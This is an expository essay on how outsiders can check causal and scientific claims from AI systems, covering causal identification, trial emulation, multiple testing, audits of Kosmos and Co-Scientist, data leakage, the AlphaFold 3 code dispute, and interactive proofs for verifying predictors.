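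An AI system that has only observational data faces the same limit as anyone else with that data. It may correctly claim that X causes Y, but an outsider can't confirm the claim without intervening on X or examining the mechanism that produced the data.

### Identification

A causal effect is identified if the data and the stated assumptions together determine its size. For the two coins, the data alone aren't enough. If we also assume that Y cannot affect X and that no hidden common cause affects both, only model A is left, and forcing X to be 1 must make Y equal 1.

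Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give a more realistic example, with an invented population facing a deadly disease. A quarter of the people have natural resistance to it. Most of the resistant people also have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the others. Their model implies these survival rates:

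| Patients | Share of population | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal blood pressure | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |
| Everyone, as observed | 100% | 74% | 32% |

The bottom row makes the drug look very effective, but most of the people who took it were resistant to the disease anyway. To find out what would happen if everybody took it, we can weight each group by its share of the whole population:

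P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

Here X is the drug, Y is survival, Z is blood pressure, and "do" means that somebody forces X to have the value x. The sum runs over both blood-pressure groups. If everybody took the drug, about 25% would survive (0.2375 × 100% + 0.7625 × 1.6%), compared with about 40% if nobody took it.

An outsider can check much of this reasoning without knowing who or what produced it. They can check mathematically whether the formula follows from the assumptions. Bareinboim (2025) describes a procedure that takes a causal question, a set of assumptions and the available data, and determines whether the answer can be computed from those assumptions and data. Anyone with the patients' records can then redo the arithmetic.

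The assumptions are harder to check. The formula is right only if nothing apart from blood pressure links the doctors' choices to the patients' chances of survival. But a hidden factor could determine each patient's blood pressure, treatment and survival, producing exactly the same table even though the drug did nothing. Bareinboim and colleagues show that a hidden factor of this kind could also explain any other relationship in observational data. More patients would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't rule out such a factor.

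### The causal hierarchy

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels:

1. Seeing: how likely is a patient who took the drug to survive?
2. Doing: how likely would patients be to survive if we gave them the drug?
3. Imagining: would this patient, who took the drug and died, have lived without it?

The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues states that, for almost every system of causes, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level open. "Almost every" means that a system picked at random from any smooth probability distribution has zero chance of being an exception. Ibeling and Icard (2021) reach a similar conclusion using different mathematics in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*.

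Causal knowledge is still possible under the theorem. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that people can often answer higher-level questions by adding assumptions, as in the blood-pressure example, but those assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the lower-level data.

A randomised trial answers questions about doing. A coin, or a computer's equivalent, decides who gets the drug, so nothing about the patients can influence both their treatment and their recovery. But even a perfect trial can leave questions about imagining open. Suppose half of the patients recover on the drug and half recover on a placebo, a dummy pill. At least two very different populations would produce this result:

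| | Recover either way | Recover only with the drug | Recover only without it | Never recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug does nothing | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| The drug helps some and harms as many | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Suppose that in one population, half the patients recover whether or not they take a drug, and the other half do not recover either way. In a second population, half the patients recover only if they take the drug, and the other half recover only if they don't. A trial of a million people could not tell these populations apart, because each person gets either the drug or the placebo, and about half of each group would recover in both populations. If a patient took the drug and did not recover, the drug made no difference in the first population but prevented recovery in the second.

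A trial can limit how many patients a drug could have helped or harmed. If 70% recover on the drug and 40% on the placebo, the share of patients the drug helps must exceed the share it harms by 30 percentage points. It could help 30% and harm nobody, help 60% and harm 30%, or anything in between. An AI system that states the exact split must be relying on something besides the trial's results.

### How often medical records agree with trials

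Trials are slow and expensive, so researchers also estimate drug effects from medical records. The RCT-DUPLICATE project tested how well this works by using American insurance claims to try to reproduce 32 randomised trials, two of which were still running. Wang and Schneeweiss reported the results in 2023 in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*.

For each trial, the team found people who had started taking one of the two treatments and matched them on more than 100 characteristics, such as age and earlier illnesses. They registered each plan publicly before comparing outcomes. One of the trials, LEADER, found that a diabetes drug lowered the rate of serious cardiovascular events by 13%. In the insurance records, people on the drug had a 43% lower rate before matching and an 18% lower rate after it, so matching removed most of the discrepancy with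 the trial.

| Measure of agreement | All 32 trials | 16 closely reproduced | Other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same verdict on statistical significance, at least in part | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate from records within the trial's 95% confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be due to chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

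These figures probably overstate how well such studies do in general, because the team chose trials that looked possible to reproduce and decided how to divide the reproductions into close and less close ones after the main analysis. The two unfinished trials are stronger evidence, because the team registered its plans and made its predictions before the trials' results were public. Both predictions agreed with the trials on all three yes-or-no measures.

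The worst disagreement was over IMPACT, a trial of inhaled drugs for chronic lung disease. The trial found that the treatment lowered the rate of flare-ups by 15%, while the insurance records showed a 13% increase. Patients in the trial had to stop their usual medicine when they joined, which can bring on flare-ups, and patients in the records had no equivalent interruption. The two studies may therefore have answered slightly different questions. Wang and Schneeweiss say the effects of such differences are hard to separate from those of hidden common causes and chance.

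A later review of 106 pairs of trial emulations and randomised trials, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, found moderate agreement, which was again better when researchers copied the trial's design more closely. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which covers 29 earlier reviews, found little difference between trials and observational studies on average but a lot of disagreement in individual cases. A reader with only one observational result therefore can't rely much on the average.

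Harvard Gazette's *Real-world answers for patients running out of time* (2026) describes how the project's leaders propose to use such studies with more confidence. They first check that their method reproduces the result of a known trial, then apply it to patients the trial didn't cover. Outsiders could ask the developer of a closed model to do the same, preferably with trials whose results are not yet public, since the model might have had access to published results. Repeated success would support the method, though a hidden common cause could still bias the next estimate.

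An outsider would need the patients' records to repeat one of the Boston analyses. American privacy rules don't allow the team to share the records, but the team will consider requests to rerun an analysis on its own system.

### Partial checks

Several checks can expose a faulty causal claim even without a trial. Each can refute something specific, but none can rule out a hidden common cause.

#### Negative controls

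A negative control is an outcome that the treatment should not affect. For example, a drug that prevents blood clots has no obvious effect on pneumonia. In one RCT-DUPLICATE study comparing two such drugs, patients on one drug had 17% fewer hospital stays for pneumonia than patients on the other. Those patients may have been healthier to begin with, in ways that the matching did not account for.

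The team checked 35 control outcomes, for which they already knew roughly what to expect, including some that a drug was known to raise or lower, and got the expected result for 83% of them. But the controls were a poor guide to whether the main result was right. In five of the six cases where the control result was unexpected, the main result agreed strongly with the trial. The IMPACT study passed its pneumonia check, although its main result was in the wrong direction. A failed control is evidence against the assumption that the groups were alike, but the bias may be too small to matter for the main result. Even when a control passes, it can miss a hidden cause that affects only the main outcome.

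#### Instrumental inequalities

Chance sometimes partly determines who takes a drug. Suppose a health service sends a random half of its patients a letter encouraging them to take a drug. Researchers call the letter an instrument if it affects recovery only by changing who takes the drug. They can then use it to learn about the drug's effect, even if hidden causes influence which patients follow the advice.

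In 1995 Pearl found a way to test whether something could be a valid instrument. Suppose a letter sent to some patients is used as an instrument to study a drug's effect on recovery. Of the patients who got the letter, 80% took the drug and recovered. Of those who didn't, 30% took the drug and failed to recover. If the letter affects recovery only through the drug, at least 80% of all patients would recover on the drug and at least 30% would not. These add up to 110%, which is impossible. Perhaps the letter also affected recovery in another way, such as by advising patients to stop smoking.

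The test uses only percentages that a developer could publish, so outsiders can apply it without access to the model. But many bad instruments pass it. For example, if the letter's advice about smoking had helped only a few patients, the total could easily have stayed below 100%.

#### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain a result away. The best-known case is smoking. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Smokers got the disease about nine times as often as non-smokers. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed in 1959 that such a gene could explain the whole difference only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

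If smoking had no effect and only carriers of the gene got lung cancer, smokers would get the disease nine times as often as non-smokers only if the gene were nine times as common among them. If some non-carriers also got the disease, the gene would have to be more than nine times as common among smokers. So if 12% of non-smokers carried the gene, at least 108% of smokers would have to carry it, which is impossible.

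This argument rules out weak hidden causes, but someone still has to judge whether a strong one is plausible. It also shows that a hidden factor only slightly more common in one group could explain a small effect. For example, if an AI system reports that coffee drinkers get some disease 1.2 times as often as other people, a factor present in 60% of coffee drinkers and 50% of everyone else could be enough to explain it.

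### Testing a drug that AI proposed

Checking a mathematical proof usually takes less work than finding it, but in medicine checking a claim can take more work than producing it. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein TNIK as a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a drug that blocks TNIK. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, it took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* puts the cost at about $150,000, a figure from the industry itself. By comparison, *Precision oncology in the age of AI* notes that developing an approved drug often takes over a decade and costs more than $1 billion.

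After a first safety trial in 78 healthy people, Insilico ran a phase 2a trial, an early test in patients (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath.

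Forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. With about 18 patients in each group, these averages are very uncertain. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 for the 60-milligram group and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo group. Combining the two gives a difference of 118.7 millilitres, with an interval of roughly −11 to 248. This interval narrowly includes zero, so the data don't rule out the possibility of no benefit. GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate* reports that patients on the other two doses did not improve meaningfully.

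Promising early results in this disease have misled researchers before. Another drug, ziritaxestat, also looked encouraging in a small 12-week trial. But it did not slow the decline in lung function in two larger trials, which had 1,306 patients in total and were stopped early in 2021.

Insilico Medicine announced on 9 September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose in its phase 3 trial of rentosertib. The company plans to give 320 patients either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Respiratory Therapy reports that the main measure will be how fast their forced vital capacity declines over a year. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company expects the first results in December 2029 and hopes for approval in September 2030. Alex Zhavoronkov, the chief executive, told reporters that after the discovery stage "you're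 moving with the speed of traffic". Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019, so testing the candidate will have taken about nine years, compared with 18 months to find it.

The doctors running the trial don't need access to Insilico's AI, because they are testing the drug, not the reasoning that led to it. A good result would show that rentosertib slows the disease on average in patients like these. It wouldn't by itself show that the drug works by blocking TNIK, since it might also act on something else.

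### Causes of single events

Some causal claims are about a single event that nobody can repeat. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of patients who went without a treatment and died. No experiment can show whether the treatment would have saved those patients.

Data about other people can sometimes help estimate how likely it is that smoking caused a particular person's lung cancer. Suppose 9% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer, and there is no hidden common cause. Then about 1% of smokers would have got it without smoking, so smoking caused the disease in at least eight of every nine smokers who have it. A particular smoker with lung cancer still can't find out whether smoking caused theirs.

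For some events, identifying the cause depends on which causal model one accepts. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) notes that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define the actual cause of an event relative to a model and a particular set of circumstances. Suppose a dam fails in a storm while debris is blocking its spillway, the channel that lets excess water out, and an AI system blames the debris. The failure is consistent with a model in which the dam would have survived with a clear spillway, and also with one in which the storm would have destroyed it anyway.

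Engineers can still make progress by using general laws about water that people have tested many times elsewhere. If rain gauges show that 500 cubic metres of water were arriving each second, and a clear spillway could carry 800, the debris was probably to blame.

Historians have no such laws for politics. An AI system might claim that the First World War would not have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo in 1914. Readers can check the documents it cites, and a newly found order to attack, signed before the assassination, would count heavily against the claim. But nobody can rerun 1914 without the assassination, so readers have no outcome to score the claim against, as with a probability for a unique event, and several incompatible accounts may pass every check.

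### Would opening the model help?

Suppose a closed model reports, based on hospital records, that a common drug prevents dementia. With access to its logs and code, an outsider might learn which records it used, which differences between patients it adjusted for, and whether it had searched through many drugs before finding this one. If it had not adjusted for income, that would be a good reason to doubt the claim, because richer people may be both more likely to get the drug and less likely to develop dementia.

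Access to the model can therefore reveal an assumption without showing whether it is true. For example, the code may explicitly assume that there is no hidden common cause, but an outsider would still have to find out whether that is true of the patients. The developer could also publish the assumptions, the formula and the list of adjustments while keeping the weights private, which would give critics most of what they need to look for mistakes.

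A model's weights may not contain the answer to a causal question. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) studies a family of causal systems in which a short, fixed-length description is enough to answer every question about what an observer would see, but the information needed to answer every question about interventions grows with the square of the number of variables. A model trained only to predict the observations could do so perfectly without learning most of the causal facts. This is a worst case, and real models are usually also trained on text about many experiments.

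If the dementia claim turned out to rest on an experiment, such as a randomised trial the company never published, outsiders would want to see the protocol and patient data. They could then test the claim directly, without the model's weights.

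## Failed attempts, training data and error rates that outputs do not show

If an AI system reports that a common drug prevents dementia, the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how many drugs it examined, because a search through enough drugs will turn up a few that look protective by luck. By contrast, if the system failed a thousand times to prove a theorem before succeeding, those failures would have no bearing on whether the theorem is true.

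If a check accepts a fraction e of false claims and a system submits N false claims, the check will accept N × e of them on average. For a proof assistant's kernel, e is zero unless the kernel has a bug, so N × e stays at zero however large N is. For a statistical test, researchers usually set e at 5% or 1%, so the expected number of false acceptances grows with N.

### A thousand hypotheses

Suppose an AI system tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. The test passes every true hypothesis and 1% of the false ones. About 10 of the 990 false hypotheses pass along with the 10 true ones, so about half of those that pass are false.

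An AI system's write-up may correctly state that a false hypothesis would pass its test only 1% of the time. That sounds like strong evidence, but to judge it, the reader needs to know how many hypotheses the system tested and how many passed. If 20 out of 1,000 passed, luck would account for about ten of them, and a reader who sees only one of the 20 can't tell whether it is one of those ten. If 20 out of 100 passed, luck would account for about one.

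Developers can allow for the number of attempts by making the test stricter, for example with the Bonferroni correction. To keep the chance of even one false acceptance below 5% across 1,000 hypotheses, they can require results that luck would produce at most 0.005% of the time, which is 5% divided by 1,000. The reader still has to trust the developer's count of the hypotheses tested.

Retesting on new data largely removes the need for the count. If the 20 hypotheses are retested, the 10 true ones pass again, but each false one has only a 1% chance of passing, so about 99% of those that pass are true. An outsider who has just one of the findings can also retest it, provided that the system never saw the new data. But retesting requires another study, which for dementia could mean following patients for years.

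AI has made failed attempts very cheap. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites one system that wrote complete research papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. At $15 each, a developer could generate 1,000 papers for about $15,000, publish the best 20 and delete the rest, and readers could not tell from the published papers that the others had existed.

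A single study can also involve many attempts. Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research question and spends up to 12 hours reading papers and writing code. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run includes 166 data-analysis tasks.

In one run, Kosmos studied a DNA variant that seems to protect against type 2 diabetes. It predicted that the variant disrupts the binding of 12 proteins that switch genes on and off, then searched several databases for evidence that any of them controls the five nearby genes. One protein, ATF3, had a match that would occur by chance 4.2% of the time. But if none of the 12 had a real connection, and each got one independent test at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Using several databases could raise it further. The link to ATF3 is therefore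 weak, which readers can work out only because Mitchener and colleagues described the search. Other genetic evidence supports a role for one of the five genes, so part of the explanation may well be right.

### Successes chosen for display

Announcements of AI discoveries usually feature the proposals that worked. Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents, built on its Gemini language model, that propose scientific hypotheses and rank them in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes using it to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood. Cancer specialists chose five of 30 top-ranked candidates for laboratory testing, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. Co-Scientist was also given the harder task of finding drugs with no earlier evidence against this disease.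 Experts picked three of those candidates, and only one had a clear effect.

The specialists picked the five drugs they thought most promising, so three successes out of five isn't a success rate for all 30. Even if they had picked at random, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. To narrow that range, researchers would have to test more of the other 25.

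Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that success with cells in a dish is also far from a proven treatment. One of the three drugs, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with leukaemia patients who had received many other treatments. Co-Scientist suggested giving it earlier in the disease, which that trial hadn't tested.

Selective reporting also affects what the AI system reads. Co-Scientist relies on published, freely available papers, and Gottweis and colleagues list its lack of access to negative results as a limitation. If ten laboratories had tried a drug, found it useless and published nothing, Co-Scientist could not distinguish it from a drug that nobody had tried.

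### How often Kosmos is right

Measuring an error rate requires a sample that was not selected for its successes. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked scientists in the relevant fields to judge them. Without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited for each statement, the scientists either did their own analysis or searched the literature, then marked the statement as supported or refuted. The counts below are the only ones that fit the percentages given in the paper.

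| Basis of the statement | Judged accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Kosmos was least accurate when interpreting its results, which is usually the part readers care about most. Mitchener and colleagues think it tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable ones. A typical Kosmos discovery contains 25 claims, so at 79.4% accuracy about five would be wrong, without the reader knowing which.

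These figures are rough. The synthesis figure is based on only 19 statements, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. The developers also chose the three reports as "representative". When a scientist was unsure because a statement was badly formed, the developers clarified it and asked again. An outsider who drew about 250 statements at random from many reports could estimate the overall accuracy to within about five percentage points. The evaluation dates from November 2025, so newer systems may do better.

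The paper mainly presents seven discoveries, but it gives no comparable figure for them. Mitchener and colleagues mention that preliminary runs for three of the seven came out differently depending on how people had prepared the data, but they don't show those results. They also say that repeated runs may not arrive at the same discoveries.

#### An outside audit

Outsiders can audit Kosmos if the data behind its claims are public. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) audited three of its hypotheses about radiation and cancer by comparing the genes Kosmos had named with thousands of genes, or sets of genes, drawn at random from the same data.

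- Kosmos had claimed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation in another set of genes. The correlation went slightly the wrong way, and 75.6% of random gene sets had one at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat called the claim false.
- It had named two genes as predictors of how breast cancer cells respond. One, OGT, did no better than many random genes. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched.
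- It had proposed 12 genes for predicting whether prostate cancer returns after treatment. They ranked patients better than about 98% of random sets, but the size of the effect was unremarkable, so the verdict was uncertain.

The first verdict is too strong, because the data covered only four kinds of cell, too few to do much to confirm or refute the claim. Four items can appear in 24 orders, so even a perfect match or a perfect reversal would arise by chance 2 times in 24, or about 8% of the time.

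How much the CDO1 result means depends on how Kosmos found the gene. If 0.39% of genes do as well as CDO1, a dataset covering 20,000 genes would contain 78 of them. The result is impressive if Kosmos picked CDO1 based on existing biological knowledge and then checked the correlation. But if it ranked every gene and reported one from near the top, a strong correlation was guaranteed. Nusrat and Nusrat point out that Kosmos also drew on the literature, but they tested the gene on the same data that Kosmos used. A log of the search or a test on new cells would help settle the question.

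### Whether the answer was already available

In 2025 Google publicised a result about how genes spread between bacteria, which the press reported under headlines such as Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*. The problem concerned mobile pieces of DNA that carry genes for antibiotic resistance. These pieces build a protein shell like a virus's but lack the tail that a virus uses to inject its DNA into a bacterium. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same pieces had got into many different species. After years of experiments, they had found that the shells pick up tails from various viruses, which infect different bacteria.

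Before publishing this, they put the question to Co-Scientist. Two days later it returned a list of hypotheses with the right one at the top.

Co-Scientist could not simply have read the answer, though Penadés, one of the researchers, said, "Everything was already published, but in different bits." *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) describes the finding as unpublished at the time, and Horizons' *Large language models* reports that a pending patent had held it back. The researchers gave the system their question, the introduction to their paper and its list of references. They had already reported in 2023 that the pieces of DNA they were studying take tails from viruses. According to Kowatek's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, they thought then that the tails had to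 come from a virus infecting the same cell, and learned only later that the DNA's shells can also pick up loose tails outside the cell.

The remaining step was therefore fairly short, and Co-Scientist may have managed it partly by overlooking a restriction that the researchers wrongly believed in. This fits poorly with Gottweis and colleagues' statement that the system worked from "only minimal background information". Still, the step wasn't trivial for AI at the time. Penadés says the team tried other AI systems and none found the answer, even though some had been given the paper containing it. Maria Liakata, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons she wasn't surprised that AI could combine existing information into new knowledge, but described the study as more of a showcase.

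The experiments still show that the shells take tails from different viruses, whoever suggested the idea. Whether the model can make such discoveries is in doubt, and one correct answer is little evidence of how often it would succeed. Google DeepMind (2026) says that Co-Scientist can explore thousands of research directions. To judge its record, an outsider would need the exact material it received for each problem and its answers to every problem scientists tried, including the failures.

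Three of Kosmos's seven discoveries reproduce findings that people had already made. Mitchener and colleagues say that Kosmos did not look these findings up during its runs, which a reader can confirm by checking its logs. But one of the three had already been published, so it might have been in the training data of the language model inside Kosmos, and the logs would not show that.

An outsider could check whether a model had already seen an answer by searching its training data. Since 2025, the Allen Institute for AI has offered a tool for its open OLMo models that finds passages in the training data matching a model's answer word for word. A company could provide the same service for a closed model without releasing the data. A match would show that the model had seen the answer, but finding no match would be weaker evidence that it had not, because the training data might contain the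 same idea in other words.

### Leaked test data

Leakage occurs when information about the test reaches a model in advance, and it can make the model's error rate look lower than it is. For example, a developer might split a collection of chest X-rays at random into training and test sets, so that some patients have scans in both. The model can then do well on the test by recognising patients instead of diseases.

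*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, a 2023 survey by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Some models had used information that would not be available in practice. For instance, a model can predict high blood pressure very accurately if its inputs include whether the patient takes drugs for it.

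Kapoor and Narayanan also examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars for which the complete code and data were available. Four claimed that complex machine-learning models clearly beat logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, and all four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing numbers using the training and test data together, so the test no longer measured performance on unseen cases. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models' advantage disappeared. Someone reading only the papers could hardly have spotted the errors. By 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's list of papers with leakage had grown to 648, in 30 fields.

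A test can also be too easy even if it contains no exact copies of the training data. In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025), Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and several similar programs on about 2,600 structures of small molecules attached to proteins, all of which appeared after the programs' training data ended. The programs did well when the training data included a similar structure and much worse when it didn't. An average over all 2,600 would therefore overstate how well the programs work for a chemist designing an unusual drug.

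To do this, Škrinjar's group needed to know which structures the programs were trained on, and they could find out because those structures came from a public archive. They also needed thousands of AlphaFold 3 runs.

### The dispute over AlphaFold 3

When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024, outsiders could not have run that test. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released no code with the paper, only a website for non-commercial use that allowed ten predictions a day.

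Ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, protested to the journal in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had refereed the paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. They also complained that the website did not accept new drug-like molecules, so nobody could test one of the paper's central claims, and that its daily limit prevented large-scale tests. The companies had published pseudocode, an outline of the program in words and symbols, but the scientists expected that turning it into a working program would take months. Even then, a rebuilt program might behave differently from the original.

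In Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal accepts exceptions to its code-sharing policy and that its editors weigh matters such as biosecurity when deciding. In such cases they ask for alternatives, such as pseudocode. Google DeepMind gave a different reason, saying that the website struck the right balance between access for researchers and the company's commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* notes that the company never explicitly cited biosecurity.

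One reader of Retraction Watch called the complaint ridiculous. The reader put the limit at 20 predictions a day and calculated that a dozen students could together produce about 7,000 structures a month. That would have been enough for a decent test of the molecules the website accepted, but would not have helped test the ones it refused.

The letter was right that outsiders could not check the claimed accuracy for new drugs. They could still use X-rays to check any single structure the paper published. But a chemist using AlphaFold 3 mostly wants structures that nobody has measured, and so needs to know how often the model is wrong for similar molecules.

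The companies changed course within days, promising to release the model for academic use within six months after more than 500 people had signed the letter. By the end of May the letter had over 1,000 signatures, and GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst* reports that one research group had started to rebuild the system from the pseudocode. Google DeepMind released the code on 11 November 2024. *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024) notes that people who wanted the weights had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval. Only academics could get them, so scientists at drug companies still couldn't run the original model on their own molecules.

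In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a successor to AlphaFold 3, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine. In a technical report, the company said the new system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test with small molecules, but it did not disclose how the system works or release its code or weights. Outsiders can check a particular prediction if the company publishes it, but they can't confirm the claimed accuracy unless Isomorphic agrees to a blind test such as CASP.

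### What outsiders could ask for

People who want to check a closed model often ask for its weights, but other kinds of access may be more useful and easier for a company to grant.

| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The error rate on new problems that the outsider chooses | How the model reached a published result |
| Attempt logs | How many hypotheses the system tried, and which successes the developer left out | Attempts that the developer did not log |
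| Raw data | Mistakes in the analysis or interpretation | Faulty or invented measurements |
| Analysis code | Leakage, and differences between the stated method and the actual one | Other analyses that the developer tried and dropped |
| Training-data search | Whether the model had seen a "discovery" or a test question | The same idea in different words |
| Weights | The error rate on large or confidential tests, using a version that the company can't change | The training data and the failed attempts |

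An outsider can estimate a model's error rate by querying it with problems that have known answers and weren't in its training data. Querying the model can also help them find some of the errors that Dwork and colleagues showed a tester would miss with only predictions and outcomes. But the company could in principle use a better or worse model in its product than the one the outsider tested. Outsiders who have the weights can run the same version as often as they like without showing the company their questions.

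Logs are more useful than weights for checking a single statistical finding. A reader can't learn from the weights that a system tested 999 other drugs, because those tests happened after training. But a developer can omit a failed run from the logs. One remedy is to register the hypothesis and planned analysis publicly before looking at the data, as the RCT-DUPLICATE team did for its studies of medical records. This works only if the developer registers every study and can't have looked at the data beforehand.

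Outsiders can check more when they have both raw data and code. The critics of A-Lab needed only its X-ray measurements to dispute what its robots had made, but code also makes it possible to check that a program does what the paper describes. Ma lists mismatches between code and paper among the new problems with AI-generated papers, and Kong and colleagues note that AI-written code can run without errors while carrying out the wrong procedure.

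### Proving that a predictor is close to the best

In some cases a developer can prove that a predictor is good without giving any of this access. Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff developed this idea in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021). An untrusted prover, such as a company, has trained a predictor on a lot of data, and a verifier with much less data wants to check whether it is nearly as good as the best one of its type. The two can exchange messages, and the verifier should reject a bad predictor with high probability even if the prover lies.

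Suppose, for example, that a company sells a blood test that labels people as sick if the level of a certain substance reaches a cutoff. The company says that its cutoff gives the wrong answer for 12% of people and that no other cutoff would do much better. The verifier can estimate the 12% by trying the test on a few hundred randomly chosen people. The company can support its claim about every other cutoff with a certificate. The company names a level L and says that 10% of all people are sick with a reading below L, while another 10% are healthy with a reading above L.

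- Any cutoff at L or higher misses all the sick people below L.
- Any cutoff lower than L wrongly labels all the healthy people above L as sick.

Every cutoff therefore misclassifies at least 10% of people, so the company's 12% error rate is within two percentage points of the best possible. The verifier only has to confirm the two 10% figures on the same random sample.

With one cutoff the saving is small, because finding a good cutoff doesn't take much data either. The saving becomes large when a predictor has many parts, such as a separate cutoff for each of d groups of people. The number of examples needed to learn all the cutoffs grows in proportion to d. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that for a problem of this kind, the number needed to verify them grows only as the square root of d, apart from minor factors. If d rises from 100 to 10,000, the learner needs about 100 times as many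 examples and the verifier only about 10 times as many. The prover describes how the data are spread across the groups, and the verifier tests whether a random sample fits that description. This takes far fewer examples than working out the description from scratch.

The company's failed attempts don't matter here, as long as the verifier draws the sample after receiving the certificate. A company that had tried a million cutoffs and kept the one that performed best by chance would gain nothing, because that result wouldn't carry over to the new people in the verifier's sample.

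For another family of predictors, Goldwasser and colleagues found that the verifier needs only random examples, while the prover needs answers for inputs it chooses, which may require special experiments. They also found a family for which checking takes nearly as many examples as learning. The verifier always needs some correctly labelled data of its own, so the method can't check a forecast whose outcome is decades away. The method also guarantees only that a predictor is close to the best of its type. If the substance in the blood has little to do with the disease, even the best cutoff might be wrong for 40% of people.

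## Claims whose outputs are kept secret

A developer sometimes withholds a result as well as the model behind it, because publishing the result could help someone do harm. An outsider then has only the claim, and must either find a way to check it without seeing the result or rely on people who have seen it.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

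*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December three US agencies said AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

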